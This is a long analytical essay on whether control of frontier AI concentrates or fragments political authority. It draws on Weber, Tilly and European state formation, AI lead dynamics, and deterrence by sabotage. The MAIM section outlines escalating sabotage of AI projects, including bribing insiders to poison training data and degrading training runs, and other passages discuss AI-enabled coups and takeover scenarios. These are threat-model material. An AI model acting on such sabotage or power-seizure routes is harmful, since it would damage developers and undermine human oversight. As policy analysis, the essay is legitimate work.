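# Does concentrated control of advanced AI concentrate or fragment political authority?

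## What would concentrated or fragmented political authority look like?

Political authority is the standing ability to make binding decisions for a population and have people obey them. In most countries it belongs to a state, where a parliament makes law, courts apply it, and police and an army enforce it. A small number of companies and governments control the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, which raises the question of who will hold political authority in future. The companies are frontier developers, organisations that build AI systems at or near the best available level. An AI capability is anything one of these systems can do for the person directing it, such as carrying out research, planning an operation, breaking into a computer network or running machines.

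Writers disagree about whether AI will concentrate or fragment political authority. Stead and Hobbs's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* maps routes by which AI could let one actor or a small group permanently disempower most people. Researchers who study AI-enabled coups, meaning seizures of state power in which AI systems do work that once needed many human supporters, worry about the same outcome within a single country. The economist Samuel Hammond and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, worry more about governments weakening as companies, armed groups and local factions gain abilities that only states used to have, though Suleyman expects some concentration as well. The disagreement is partly about facts, but it also comes from people using "power", "control" and "authority" interchangeably.

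### State, coercion and authority

Most discussions of the state start from *Politics as a Vocation* (1919), a lecture by the German sociologist Max Weber. It defines the modern state as a community of people whose claim to "the monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force" succeeds throughout its territory. Others may use force, but only as far as the state permits, as when a nightclub bouncer throws someone out. Weber defined the state by its means, force, because he thought no list of purposes would distinguish states from other organizations.

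No real state has a perfect monopoly on legitimate force, so anyone counting states needs a looser definition. In *The Economic Origins of the Territorial State*, Abramson (2016) set out to list every European state between 1100 and 1790. He dropped the word "legitimate" and asked only who had a clear preponderance of the means of coercion over a fixed territory. To decide whether a place was one state or several, he checked whether a foreign power occupied it, whether it could tax, and whether it shared an executive with its neighbours.

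Coercion here means threatened or actual harm to people or their possessions that those people know about. The definition comes from Charles Tilly, a historian and sociologist of European state formation. A hacker who drains a bank account without anyone noticing has done harm but hasn't coerced anyone. He would be using coercion if he locked the bank's records and demanded a ransom.

Authority requires more than the power to get one's way. Unlike a robber, a tax office collects money every year from millions of people, most of whom it never has to threaten. Weber (1922), in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, defined power as the probability that someone in a social relationship can carry out his will despite resistance, on whatever basis. He defined *Herrschaft*, translated as "imperative control", as the probability that a given group of people will obey a command with a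 given content. He thought the concept of power was too broad to be much use, since almost any quality a person has can put him in a position to get his way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* draws a similar distinction. Political power works through threats and offers, and someone can have it without keeping public order. De facto authority, which can exist whether or not anyone can justify it, means that order holds and people generally follow the rules. It still takes some power, because somebody has to compel the people who will not go along.

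Most contemporary theorists think that authority exists in fact only where many subjects, or at least an important group such as officials, regard it as rightful. The philosopher Thomas Hobbes and the nineteenth-century jurist John Austin thought that commands backed by sanctions were enough. Defining authority as the standing ability to get obedience fits either view. This is useful because AI might change how much subjects' beliefs matter.

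Those beliefs are what Weber meant by legitimacy. Many philosophers instead use the word for an actual moral right to rule or a justification for using force. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) sets out both uses. Weber's sociological sense is the relevant one for predicting who will end up ruling. The political theorist David Beetham objected to it, arguing that rule is legitimate when people's beliefs could justify it, which is a stricter test than whether they believe it is legitimate.

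A ruler who commands many people normally needs a staff, and Weber argued that pay, habit and personal affection, even together, do not reliably hold a staff together. So rulers also cultivate a belief that they are entitled to command, whether from tradition, their own extraordinary gifts or law. Weber allowed that a ruler can stop pretending to his subjects that his rule is rightful if they are helpless and he and his bodyguard share an interest against them. But Weber, who was writing about human guards, thought that even then the ruler's authority over his guards has some basis, and that this basis shapes the whole regime.

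Control of an AI capability is the power to decide who may use a system, for what, and whether it runs at all. Different people can hold parts of this power. For example, a board may write the rules of use while an engineer holds the password and a landlord owns the building. Unlike political authority, this is control over a machine, and it does not by itself oblige anyone else to do anything.

### What the two words leave out

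Authority is concentrated when one person or organisation can settle disputes throughout a territory and no rival can resist. It is fragmented when several organisations each rule part of the territory or population with their own force or revenue.

Political authority can be concentrated without being despotic. In both Denmark and North Korea, no private army or rebellious province can defy the government for long. To describe how such governments differ, the sociologist Michael Mann (1984), in *The autonomous power of the state, its origins, mechanisms and results*, separated two types of state power. Despotic power is the range of things rulers can do without routinely negotiating with groups in society. Infrastructural power is the ability to reach into society and carry out decisions across the territory. A Danish government has little despotic power and a great deal of infrastructural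 power. It cannot jail an opponent on a whim, but it knows what nearly everyone earns and collects tax on it. Many old emperors had the reverse. They could execute a courtier at will but knew very little about what was going on in a village three weeks' ride away.

Checks and balances are not fragmented authority either. When a court strikes down a president's decree, the officials enforcing it stop, even though the court has no troops, because president, court and officials all belong to one legal order and draw on one treasury. Abramson counts states on the same principle. Many early modern rulers held several lands, each with its own parliament and bureaucracy, and he counts such a collection as one state as long as it had a common executive. His data treat the lands under the head of the Wittelsbach family, which at various times included Holland and Hainaut, as one state until the family's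 branches divided them.

Medieval trading towns formed leagues that sometimes cooperated very effectively, but no common authority could compel their members. The Hansa, a league of northern towns, could put forces in the field against Denmark or England. Yet when a member city refused to pay its share, the most the league could do was expel it.

The third confusion is between a rich company's economic power and political authority. Weber did not count it as authority when a big bank could force other banks into a cartel, or when a monopolist could dictate terms to customers. The bank would have authority if its managers could give the other banks orders, expect obedience whatever the orders said, and supervise the results. Weber admitted that the line is blurry, with many steps between ordinary debt and debt slavery, but the distinction matters for reading the AI literature. Stead and Hobbs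 borrow Weber's definition of *power* and count economic power and control over information alongside political and military power. By their definition, a developer that captured almost all the economic gains from AI could be part of an extreme concentration of power while governing nobody. That might be a disaster for everyone else, but preventing it would take different measures from preventing a company from taking over the government.

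### Inside organisations, inside countries, between countries

Authority can concentrate or fragment at more than one level, and a good deal of apparent disagreement comes from people looking at different ones.

The lowest level is inside an organisation, such as a company, a ministry or an army. Weber counted an employer's rules about the work process as real authority, even though the worker signed the contract freely. So a frontier developer exercises authority over its own staff. At this level, who can refuse an order matters as much as who gives it. Stead and Hobbs point out that heads of state have needed the support of generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials, and that company leaders have similarly depended on boards and executives. If AI systems did those people's work, a leader could manage without their support.

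The other two levels appear in Weber's description of politics, in a fuller translation of *Politics as a Vocation*, as the struggle over power "either among states or among groups within a state". Between countries, the extreme case of concentration is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. Bostrom allows that a singleton could be either a tyranny or a democracy, so even worldwide concentration of authority doesn't determine how the ruler treats people.

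Political authority can concentrate at one level while it fragments at another. By the end of the thirteenth century, a growning number of lords in the Holy Roman Empire, the loose union of lands that covered much of central Europe, had full jurisdiction in their own territories. They made laws, minted coins and levied tolls and taxes. Authority over the empire as a whole was fragmenting while each of these lords had firm control of his own territory, and Abramson's data count them as independent states. Elsewhere, kings concentrated authority within their kingdoms. Weber describes the modern state as beginning when a monarch takes the means of administration, war and finance away from the nobles who had owned them in their own right. But no one ruled Europe as a whole, and the kingdoms went on fighting each other.

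In a country with a working state, authority at the national level is already concentrated, almost by definition. People who fear that AI will concentrate authority in such a country are mostly afraid of a change one level down, where decisions that used to need the cooperation of a large organisation come to need only one person, or one level up, where one country overpowers the rest. People who fear fragmentation usually fear it at the national level.

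### An invented country

Suppose a country called Halvia has thirty million people, an elected president, a parliament, twelve provinces under elected governors and an army with four regional commands. The provinces run their own police, but the national treasury pays for them. A company called Tarn owns the country's only frontier AI system, and no other organisation in Halvia has anything close to it. The system can write software and break into it, plan military supply, steer drones and do most of a ministry's desk work.

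At the start, political authority in Halvia is concentrated in a constitutional state, as usual. Tarn controls a remarkable capability but has authority only over its employees. The situation could develop in at least three ways.

In the first case, the president gains command of the system, perhaps through a law passed by parliament or by sending soldiers to the data centre. Halvia remains one state, so not much changes at the national level, but authority within the government may change. If ministers must still sign off on what the system does and courts can still stop it, Halvia has gained a lot of what Mann calls infrastructural power and kept its constitution. But if the system takes orders from the president alone and does the work of officers and officials who could once have refused, authority has passed from an organisation to a person. Weber described rulers who equipped troops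 from their own granaries and armouries to make their armies personally dependent on them, and sole command of the system would give the president a more thorough form of that control.

In the second outcome, someone copies the files that make up the trained AI system, and soon each general and several of the governors run a version on their own hardware. This alone does not break up Halvia, as long as the treasury pays the provinces and officers accept reassignment. Fragmentation begins when a governor keeps the taxes raised in his province, or a general ignores an order from the capital and nobody can make him comply. If this spreads, Halvia fails Abramson's test of a common executive, even if it keeps its flag and its seat at the United Nations. Authority within a breakaway province may well be more concentrated than it ever was under the president, since the governor has his own copy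 of the system and no court above him.

In the third case, Tarn keeps the system and bargains. The state has the soldiers, but the tax office, the hospitals and army logistics now depend on Tarn. The company wants low taxes and no inspectors; the president wants exclusive military use and a promise that the service will never stop. Weber sorted states by whether the people who administer them own the tools of administration. If they do, as nobles did when they supplied their own troops and ran their own courts, the ruler has to share power with them. If the Halvian state worked through a system it could not command, it would have moved some way back towards that arrangement. Tarn would still be like Weber's big bank, which gets its way by setting terms. It would begin to govern if officials routinely carried out its instructions on any subject it chose, and if someone punished those who refused.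 It would also be governing if it collected its own taxes from a district and policed it. Short of that, the president might have to give way to Tarn often and at great expense, but only Halvia's courts could send anyone to prison.

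## Does advanced AI stay in a few hands?

Halvia had one frontier developer and nobody close behind it. In reality, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of one another for the last couple of years, as the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra notes on the blog Planned Obsolescence. How far a few developers can keep the best AI to themselves varies between layers of the technology. A frontier model needs specialised chips, which very few companies can make, and data centres to house, power and cool them. Training on those chips produces the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The weights are stored in files, so anyone who gets hold of them can copy them. The last layer is access, meaning permission to use a model, usually over the internet. Anyone with a bank card can buy access to most of the models that run on these chips.

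### Why there are so few frontier developers

Training a frontier model is expensive, and the cost keeps rising. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that the computation used for the biggest training runs has grown about 4.5 times a year since 2010. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, say that investment in training has doubled every year for nearly a decade. The final training run is only part of the cost. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 10% of its research computing on final training runs and 90% on experiments. A newcomer who already knew what to build could skip many of those experiments, which is one reason it costs less to follow the leading developers than to be one of them.

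Chips are the tightest bottleneck in advanced AI because only a few companies can produce the ones that run frontier models. Hendrycks and colleagues compare these chips to enriched uranium because both are physical goods that governments can count, track and refuse to export. Taiwan is central to making them, but no single country controls the whole supply chain. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, is as hard to replace as the Taiwanese factories that use them. A few firms therefore dominate each step of production, but the steps are spread across several countries that depend on one another.

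Data centres also need electricity, capital and the consent of the people who live nearby. Cunningham and colleagues list power and capital among the constraints that could slow the growth of computing. They also cite a count by *The Economist*, which found that developers cancelled at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026 after local opposition. These constraints slow the leaders, but they probably hurt newcomers more, since the leaders already have chips installed and connected to the grid.

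Developers can also choose to keep a finished model to themselves. In April 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos Preview was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to release publicly. It limited the model to its own staff, a small set of customers and Project Glasswing, whose members, including Apple, Google and JP Morgan Chase, were to use it to repair their own systems. OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra less. It said in its September 2026 launch announcement that it would start with a limited set of organisations and open the model to paying ChatGPT users over the following days, though the public version refuses advanced hacking requests. There are good reasons for both decisions, but each left a private company to decide who could strengthen their defences first. This kind of exclusive access also matters to people who study coups.

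### How far behind the followers are

The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). OpenAI's GPT-4 led this index for about a year, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. The second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. The lead has changed 17 times since February 2024, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks.

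That is good evidence that a small group leads in advanced AI, but poor evidence of a monopoly. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average and never by less than four. The index depends on test results, so outsiders would underestimate a developer's lead if it held back its best model.

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model, and the developer cannot take it back. Since January 2026, the best of these open-weight models have lagged the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI compares that to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If the lag holds, most of what a closed model can do today will be available within about half a year to anyone with suitable hardware, including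 armed groups.

Better algorithms cut the computation needed to train a model to a given standard about threefold each year, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. Matching an existing model therefore gets cheaper, but fewer developers can stay at the frontier, where the computation used for training grows about 4.5-fold a year. Suppose this year's best model takes 300 units of computation to train. On these trends, matching it next year will take 100 units, while staying at the frontier will take 1,350.

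Copying cuts costs further. When OpenAI announced o1, it published a graph showing that the model did better the longer it computed an answer. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) argues that the graph alone made similar systems much easier to reproduce, and that the Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training techniques. Customers who buy access to a model can also train their own models on its output. Rivals can also steal a model's weights. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, think China could very likely do this to an American model today if it wanted to.

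Stolen weights are less useful without chips, however. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a country's power to depend on both how capable its AI is and how many chips it has to run it. A Halvian governor who copied Tarn's weights onto two hundred chips would have a system that answered any one question as well as Tarn's. But if Tarn had a hundred thousand chips, it could run five hundred times as many copies. The spread of weights therefore narrows the gap in what a single copy can do, while total work remains about as unequal as the hardware.

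### How a few months could become a large gap

Cotra worries that a lead of a few months has been harmless only because progress has been fairly slow. If AI systems took over AI research and sped it up enormously, the same lead would leave competitors much further behind. She thinks there is a good chance that a company a few months ahead when AI matches human researchers would soon have a system vastly more powerful than any other, and that neither human institutions nor competing AI systems could defend against it.

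The best score on Epoch's index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and has risen by about 15 a year since. A fast case would be the tenfold speed-up that Hendrycks and colleagues use as an illustration, which would fit a decade of AI development into a year.

| Pace of progress | Points a year | Gap from a three-month lead | Gap from a seven-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before April 2024 | 8 | 2 | 4.7 |
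| Since April 2024 | 15 | 3.75 | 8.75 |
| Ten times the recent pace | 150 | 37.5 | 87.5 |

In the fast case, company A automates its research while company B is three months, or 3.75 points, behind. A gains 37.5 points in the three months B needs to reach the same stage. Once B has automated its own research, both improve at the same speed and the gap stays at 37.5 points. B would still be only three months behind, but the gap would be more than twice the 16 points by which Claude Opus 4.8 outscores Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025.

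The gap would close again if the burst ended. If A ran out of improvements after six months, B would reach the same point three months later. Cunningham and colleagues think such temporary spurts are likely, because AI will help with some parts of research more than others and some of those parts have low ceilings. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity can only get twice as fast. Whether A gained a lasting advantage would then depend on what it could do in the few months when it was far ahead.

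A company's lead on an index also doesn't show how much power it has. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the wider economy, and expect the narrow ones to accelerate first. Progress would be fastest where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics. A company with a huge lead in narrow capabilities might be able to break into almost any computer network without being much better than its competitors at running a factory.

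*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI able to replace human researchers would probably bring a century of technological progress in less than ten years. At that pace, a three-month lead in general technology would equal a lead of two and a half years at today's pace. Fields that need slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development, would lag.

An AI company could keep its best model for its own use and have it design weapons. Cotra would therefore require AI companies to offer for sale any model they use internally, with a third party checking that they comply. This would spread access while leaving the chips and weights where they are. She also considers trying to keep several companies level with each other, but this would be hard to engineer, and a tighter race would leave each company less time for safety work.

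### Is AI research speeding itself up?

AI companies report that AI is speeding up their own research to some degree. Cunningham and colleagues collect the published figures. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and its staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. Anthropic also compared Claude models with human researchers at deciding what to do next in a research project. Mythos Preview made the better decision 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for models from 2025. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

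These numbers come from companies with an interest in looking advanced, and lines of code are a weak measure of research. METR, the AI evaluation organisation where Cunningham works, surveyed technical workers, who reported their own gains as between 1.4 and 2 times. Even a real fourfold gain would not settle whether the process can sustain itself.

Cunningham and colleagues give that question a precise form. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress keeps speeding up with no growth in the number of researchers or the computing power for training. Historically, AI algorithms and the research effort behind them have both grown about threefold a year, so doubling the efficiency of algorithms has taken about a doubling of effort. Doubling efficiency also adds roughly 4.5 points to a model's ECI score. For progress to keep its pace unaided, those 4.5 extra points of capability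 would have to double research effort, which works out at about 15% per point. Above 15% progress accelerates, and below it progress gradually runs down unless someone adds people or chips. The paper writes the condition as a product of three terms:

return to research × gain in research effort per ECI point × response of capability to better algorithms > 1

With the paper's values, this is 1 × gain × 6.5 > 1, so the gain has to exceed about 0.15.

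The paper estimates the actual gain starting from February 2025, when studies could not clearly show that AI helped engineers at all. Models have improved by 16 points since then. If Anthropic's engineers are now four times as productive, the gain is about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have taken roughly a tenfold gain over the same 16 points. The paper considers fourfold very likely an overestimate, and the METR survey's range would give only 2% to 4% per point. So the feedback so far looks too weak to reach the threshold.

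This result is uncertain, though. The 9% is an average over a period in which the gain was probably rising, so the latest models may contribute more per point. The threshold is also uncertain. The paper assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but it also cites an estimate of ten times for the whole development process. With that estimate, the same formula gives a threshold of about 7%, below the 9% estimate.

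Other evidence suggests slower progress. Many algorithmic improvements have helped mainly in very large training runs. If this holds generally, an automated research team would soon lack the chips to make full use of its new methods, and the advantage would return to whoever owned the most hardware. Experiments also need chips, and good training data may run short.

A single company's feedback may be the wrong thing to measure. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models several research organisations at once and shows that when they share improvements, the field as a whole can become self-amplifying even if none of its members is. In that case, the publishing and copying that help followers keep up would also make the whole field accelerate.

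### Making a lead last

A lead in AI will not last long if others can copy the technology, so the leader would have to turn that lead into an advantage that is harder to copy. Forethought, a research organisation, considers whether a country could do this by growing its economy until the rest of the world's was tiny in comparison. Forethought calls its conclusions speculative.

Two countries that both grow at 3% a year stay the same size relative to each other. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any cognitive work a person can, might change that. Combined with robots, it would let a country invest its output in more labour, which would produce more output. Forethought represents this with an equation in which larger economies grow faster:

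Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is the economy's starting size, t is time and k is a constant. If two economies of size 60 and 40 do not trade with each other, and k is set so that the larger starts out growing at 6% a year and the smaller at 4%, they reach 150 and 67 after ten years, and 600 and 100 after fifteen. The larger economy's share of their combined size rises from 60% to 86% without any aggression. Under the equation, its size becomes infinite in under 17 years, so the equation can only describe a phase of growth.

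Trade weakens the argument, since countries that trade freely grow more like a single economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and if it tried to grow alone, the rest of the world could form a bloc and outgrow it. A country would therefore need more than half of world output to begin with. Forethought thinks this is possible. Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. The United States and its allies together are already above half. Cutting off trade would hurt any country, because none makes everything it needs, but a country whose economy was doubling every year might accept a brief setback.

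Forethought finds the objection about copying hardest to answer. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would make the most money by selling their systems to, say, German manufacturers, and the new machines would then be in Germany. To prevent this, the American government would have to block sales that its own companies were competing to make. Forethought concludes that a country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. It thinks an alliance trying to exclude authoritarian rivals, or a small group that had seized power, might make such an effort. A country that got ahead could then make its position permanent by claiming resources in space, including the sun's energy, less than a billionth of which reaches the Earth.

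A single company would find it much harder to outgrow the rest of the world. Forethought imagines a company with a monopoly on frontier AI and $1 trillion of factories, robots and other physical capital, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion. After nine months, the company would have $512 trillion if its capital doubled every month, but about $1.7 trillion if it doubled once a year, which was Forethought's estimate for the period just after AGI. Forethought now thinks very fast doubling is more plausible than it first did, because the company would by then have AI well beyond AGI. Governments would have strong reasons to step in long before the ninth month.

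All of this assumes that AI makes economies grow much faster. Forethought acknowledges that most economists do not expect that, and there is little sign of it yet. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

### Ending a lead by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that no great power would let another build superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly every cognitive task. The rival could dominate everyone else if it kept control of the AI, and would put everyone in danger if it didn't. They therefore expect states to sabotage each other's most threatening projects, and the prospect of sabotage to deter states from starting them. They call this arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with the nuclear doctrine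 of mutual assured destruction.

A state could sabotage an AI developer in escalating steps, beginning by spying on its staff and offices. It might then pay or blackmail insiders to tamper with training data, or have hackers degrade a training run so that the finished model performs poorly. Training is unpredictable enough that the developer might never know why. If that failed, the state could openly launch cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants, then fire missiles at data centres, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI.

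The authors think data centres are almost impossible to defend. Nobody can currently protect one above ground from hypersonic missiles. Building one deep underground would take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and a rival could sabotage it during construction. They want states to preserve this vulnerability by agreeing not to harden their sites, making clear what would provoke an attack and letting others inspect large projects.

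Wildeford and Delaney doubt that deterrence would work this way. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually, so it is hard to say which step would justify a strike. A state might also misjudge what a rival's model can do. Destroying a data centre might only delay a project, since the developer could rebuild or train elsewhere. Sabotage also invites retaliation. In 2018 the United States declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so Chinese leaders might risk American dominance rather than nuclear war.

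They also question whether any country would gain a dominant lead that others would need to prevent. They argue that China has been only about six months behind, that it could steal weights, and that a country with well-protected nuclear weapons can deter an opponent that has better AI. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* replies, much as Cotra does, that a country which fully automated its research could turn a lead of months into dominance. A commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's article, defending the original paper, proposes thousands of AI systems doing fully automated research as a red line. The commenter expects such a project to run for months, long enough for rivals to notice and disrupt it.

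Much depends on that estimate. At ten times the recent pace, a project that went unnoticed for three months would already be 37.5 points further along. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), points out that the arrangement assumes a level of progress that outsiders can detect and at which stepping in still prevents smarter-than-human AI. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that the arrangement is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and has the means to sabotage it. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, treats the whole idea as an example of industry insiders' hype about military AI.

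Deterrence by sabotage also relies on AI development staying concentrated in a few large, visible sites. If developers learned to train frontier models across many scattered sites, an attack on any one of them would do less damage. If they kept the large sites but secured them against hackers, states could threaten them only with missiles, which *Against racing to AGI* (2025) regards as dangerously unstable. Inspections might help with the visible sites, but if someone had already stolen the weights, inspecting those sites would not stop the thief from using the model elsewhere.

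## How did control of armed force build states and break them up?

A government or company with a long lead in AI might gain an advantage in force over everyone around it. Europe's history is the best-studied case of how such advantages affect political authority. Around 1500, the continent had more than two hundred independent states, and many lords inside them kept private armies. By the end of the First World War, it had a few dozen states, and almost all armies belonged to governments.

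The usual explanation for how states formed is war. Tilly (1985) sums it up bluntly in *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* as "War makes states". Researchers have since tested this explanation against maps, tax records and battles, and parts of it have held up better than others.

### Protection at a price

Tilly compares governments to protection rackets. A racketeer creates a danger and then charges people for reducing it. Someone who sells shelter from a danger he doesn't control is a legitimate protector. In Tilly's view, many governments act as racketeers, because they provoke or invent foreign threats, or because their own soldiers and tax collectors are the greatest danger their subjects face. He does not claim that this is all governments do, and people may decide that the courts and roads are worth the price.

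He borrows an example from the economic historian Frederic Lane to show how the business makes a profit. A prince spends £50 million a year on holding off enemies and controlling his subjects, and he collects £75 million in taxes. The remaining £25 million is his profit, which Lane calls tribute. His subjects can gain too. A merchant who pays the prince £10 for safe access to foreign markets, while foreign competitors pay their own rulers £15, has a £5 advantage over them and so has a reason to want his prince to stay in power.

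Lane also thought that protection tends towards monopoly, since two armed gangs on the same street mostly drive up each other's costs. Early European kings were nowhere near a monopoly. Cities sponsored pirates and lords sheltered bandits. Kings needed troops from some of their lords to fight a war, and those lords might take their troops over to the enemy. Before the seventeenth century, civil war reliably followed when a child inherited a throne. The Tudors gradually disarmed the great English lords by breaking up their bands of retainers and pulling down their fortresses. In France, Louis XIII's minister Richelieu began doing the same in the 1620s, but nobles were still raising armies against the crown a generation later.

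### From war to taxes to bargains

Disarming lords and fighting neighbours cost money, and Tilly's theory is mainly about what rulers had to do to raise it. A lord who wins wars comes to dominate a territory, and to hold it he takes men, food, transport and cash from the people who live there. He can plunder once with soldiers alone, but to collect every year he needs tax offices, account keepers, courts and police. These push aside the local strongmen who used to collect for themselves. He can then afford a bigger army, and the process starts again. Rulers built modern states this way without intending to, while trying to beat their rivals.

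Rulers also borrowed to pay for wars. In 1522 Francis I of France, who had just lost Milan, borrowed 200,000 francs from the merchants of Paris at 12.5% to carry on his war against the emperor Charles V. By 1715 the French crown owed about 3 billion francs, or eighteen years of its revenue. Borrowing gave lenders some hold over the king. When the crown stopped paying the Paris bonds, it helped push wealthy Parisians into the revolts of the mid-seventeenth century. Taxes that rose during a war seldom fell all the way back afterwards, so each war tended to leave the government permanently larger.

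People who had what a ruler needed could demand concessions in return. Where they resisted hard enough, rulers granted legal rights, courts of appeal and representative assemblies. Resistance worked best when some powerful people joined it. The gentry who turned against Charles I changed English institutions far more than any of the popular rebellions under the Tudors had. In Mann's terms, kings were gaining infrastructural power and giving up some despotic power in exchange.

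The harder it was to collect money for a war, the larger the government that remained afterward. Prussia had a small population and tried to match the armies of much larger neighbours, so it built an enormous bureaucracy that militarised much of German life. Holland, a rich trading economy, raised high taxes with very few officials.

### How much force, and in how few hands

In a later book, *Coercion, Capital, and European States*, Tilly distinguished the accumulation of coercive means, such as soldiers, weapons and forts, from their concentration. Accumulation is the total amount in a territory, and concentration is the degree to which a few people control it. Where both were high, national states formed. Where force was widely dispersed, the result was what he called fragmented sovereignty, as in the band of city-states and small principalities through the middle of Europe.

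Empires combined high concentration with low accumulation. An emperor might command most of the soldiers in his lands, but there were not many soldiers. He had enough to defeat any rebel and far too few to govern every district, so he left that to local rulers. Such empires often fell apart once other people acquired force of their own. Some invented numbers show how this can happen:

| Situation | Ruler's soldiers | Everyone else's | Ruler's share |
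|---|---|---|---|
| Empire | 8,000 | 2,000 | 80% |
| Five governors each raise 6,000 men | 8,000 | 32,000 | 20% |
| National state | 36,000 | 4,000 | 90% |

The emperor in the second row has lost no soldiers. He can still beat any one of his governors, but not two of them together. His old position depended on other people having little force, which he could not guarantee. The king in the third row rules a territory with as many soldiers in total, but he employs nearly all of them.

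European monarchs built larger and increasingly permanent forces under the crown's command. According to figures in Gennaioli and Voth (2015), *State Capacity and Military Conflict*, France's army and navy grew from 57,000 men in 1550 to 268,000 in 1780, and Austria's grew from 9,000 to 253,000.

Whether new soldiers end up working for the king or for the governors depends in large part on who can pay them. A governor can hire his own men if he keeps the taxes of his province, but he will struggle to if he lives on a salary from the capital.

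Before the French Revolution, every European government relied on local magnates to reach ordinary people, because no monarch could afford enough officials. Even the big kingdoms therefore had some of the weakness of an empire. Tilly describes how rulers reduced this weakness by posting their own officials in the localities and setting up police forces that were separate from the army and so less useful to a rebellious lord. Where rulers could not replace a magnate, they bought his loyalty with tax exemptions, honorary offices and claims on the treasury, so that his income depended on the crown's survival.

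### Small states in an age of big armies

Tilly admitted that his 1985 essay offered "no evidence worthy of the name". Abramson tested the theory in *The Economic Origins of the Territorial State*, using his maps of every European state between 1100 and 1790. If war favoured large states, the typical state should have grown, and small states should have disappeared first.

The typical state shrank. The median size of a state fell from about 15,100 square kilometres in 1100 to about 290 in 1790. The average rose from about 33,000 square kilometres in 1400 to 71,000 in 1790, but a few very large states such as Russia account for that increase.

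Many small states came from family settlements rather than military strength. Nassau, in western Germany, was a single county until 1255, when two brothers divided it along the river Lahn. After one of them died in 1303, his part split into three. War later reunited part of Nassau, when one of the three conquered another in 1328 and the last in 1394.

Small states also lasted longer. Among states that had already survived for a century, one at the 75th percentile of size was about a third less likely to survive the next period than one at the 25th. Abramson found no sign that this changed between the fifteenth and eighteenth centuries, when war became much more expensive and small states should have been most at risk.

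His explanation is that money could buy an army, and large kingdoms did not necessarily have more money than cities. In the fifteenth century, Venice's revenue was 60% greater than that of France and more than twice that of England or Spain. Genoa raised 40,000 men in 1295, while the French army had about 14,000 at the end of the Hundred Years War, a century and a half later. A city with enough money could hire an Italian mercenary captain and his men for a season and dismiss them when the fighting was over.

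Having the money to raise a large army did not guarantee unified command of it. In 1385 the Swabian League, an alliance of south German towns, put more than 13,000 men in the field, as many as a major power could. Three years later it lost the battle of Döffingen to a smaller force of lords. No one had overall control of the League's army, and its commanders needed the consent of some forty town representatives to change tactics.

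### Did towns cause fragmentation?

Abramson thinks some parts of Europe stayed fragmented because of their towns. Trade revived from the tenth century onwards, and in an arc from the Low Countries through the Rhineland to northern Italy it made merchants rich enough to resist a king. The number of states there kept rising after the early thirteenth century. In the rest of Europe it levelled off and began to fall in the early fifteenth. Kings could more easily build large states where there were few towns to resist them.

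A correlation between towns and small states does not prove this, because merchants might have done better under small governments. Abramson therefore used a technique called instrumental variables, which required something that made towns grow but had no other connection with politics. He chose climate. Towns needed surplus grain, and a district could feed more townspeople when its temperature was closer to the ideal for crops such as wheat. Temperatures drifted over the centuries for reasons unrelated to politics. If districts whose climate became better for wheat also gained more states, towns were probably the cause.

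He divided the map into squares of 10,000 square kilometres and compared them century by century. Doubling a square's urban population added between 0.4 and 0.9 of a state, depending on the method. Early textile and metalworking industries, which he uses as a rough sign of merchants and manufacturers, seem to account for about 40% of the effect.

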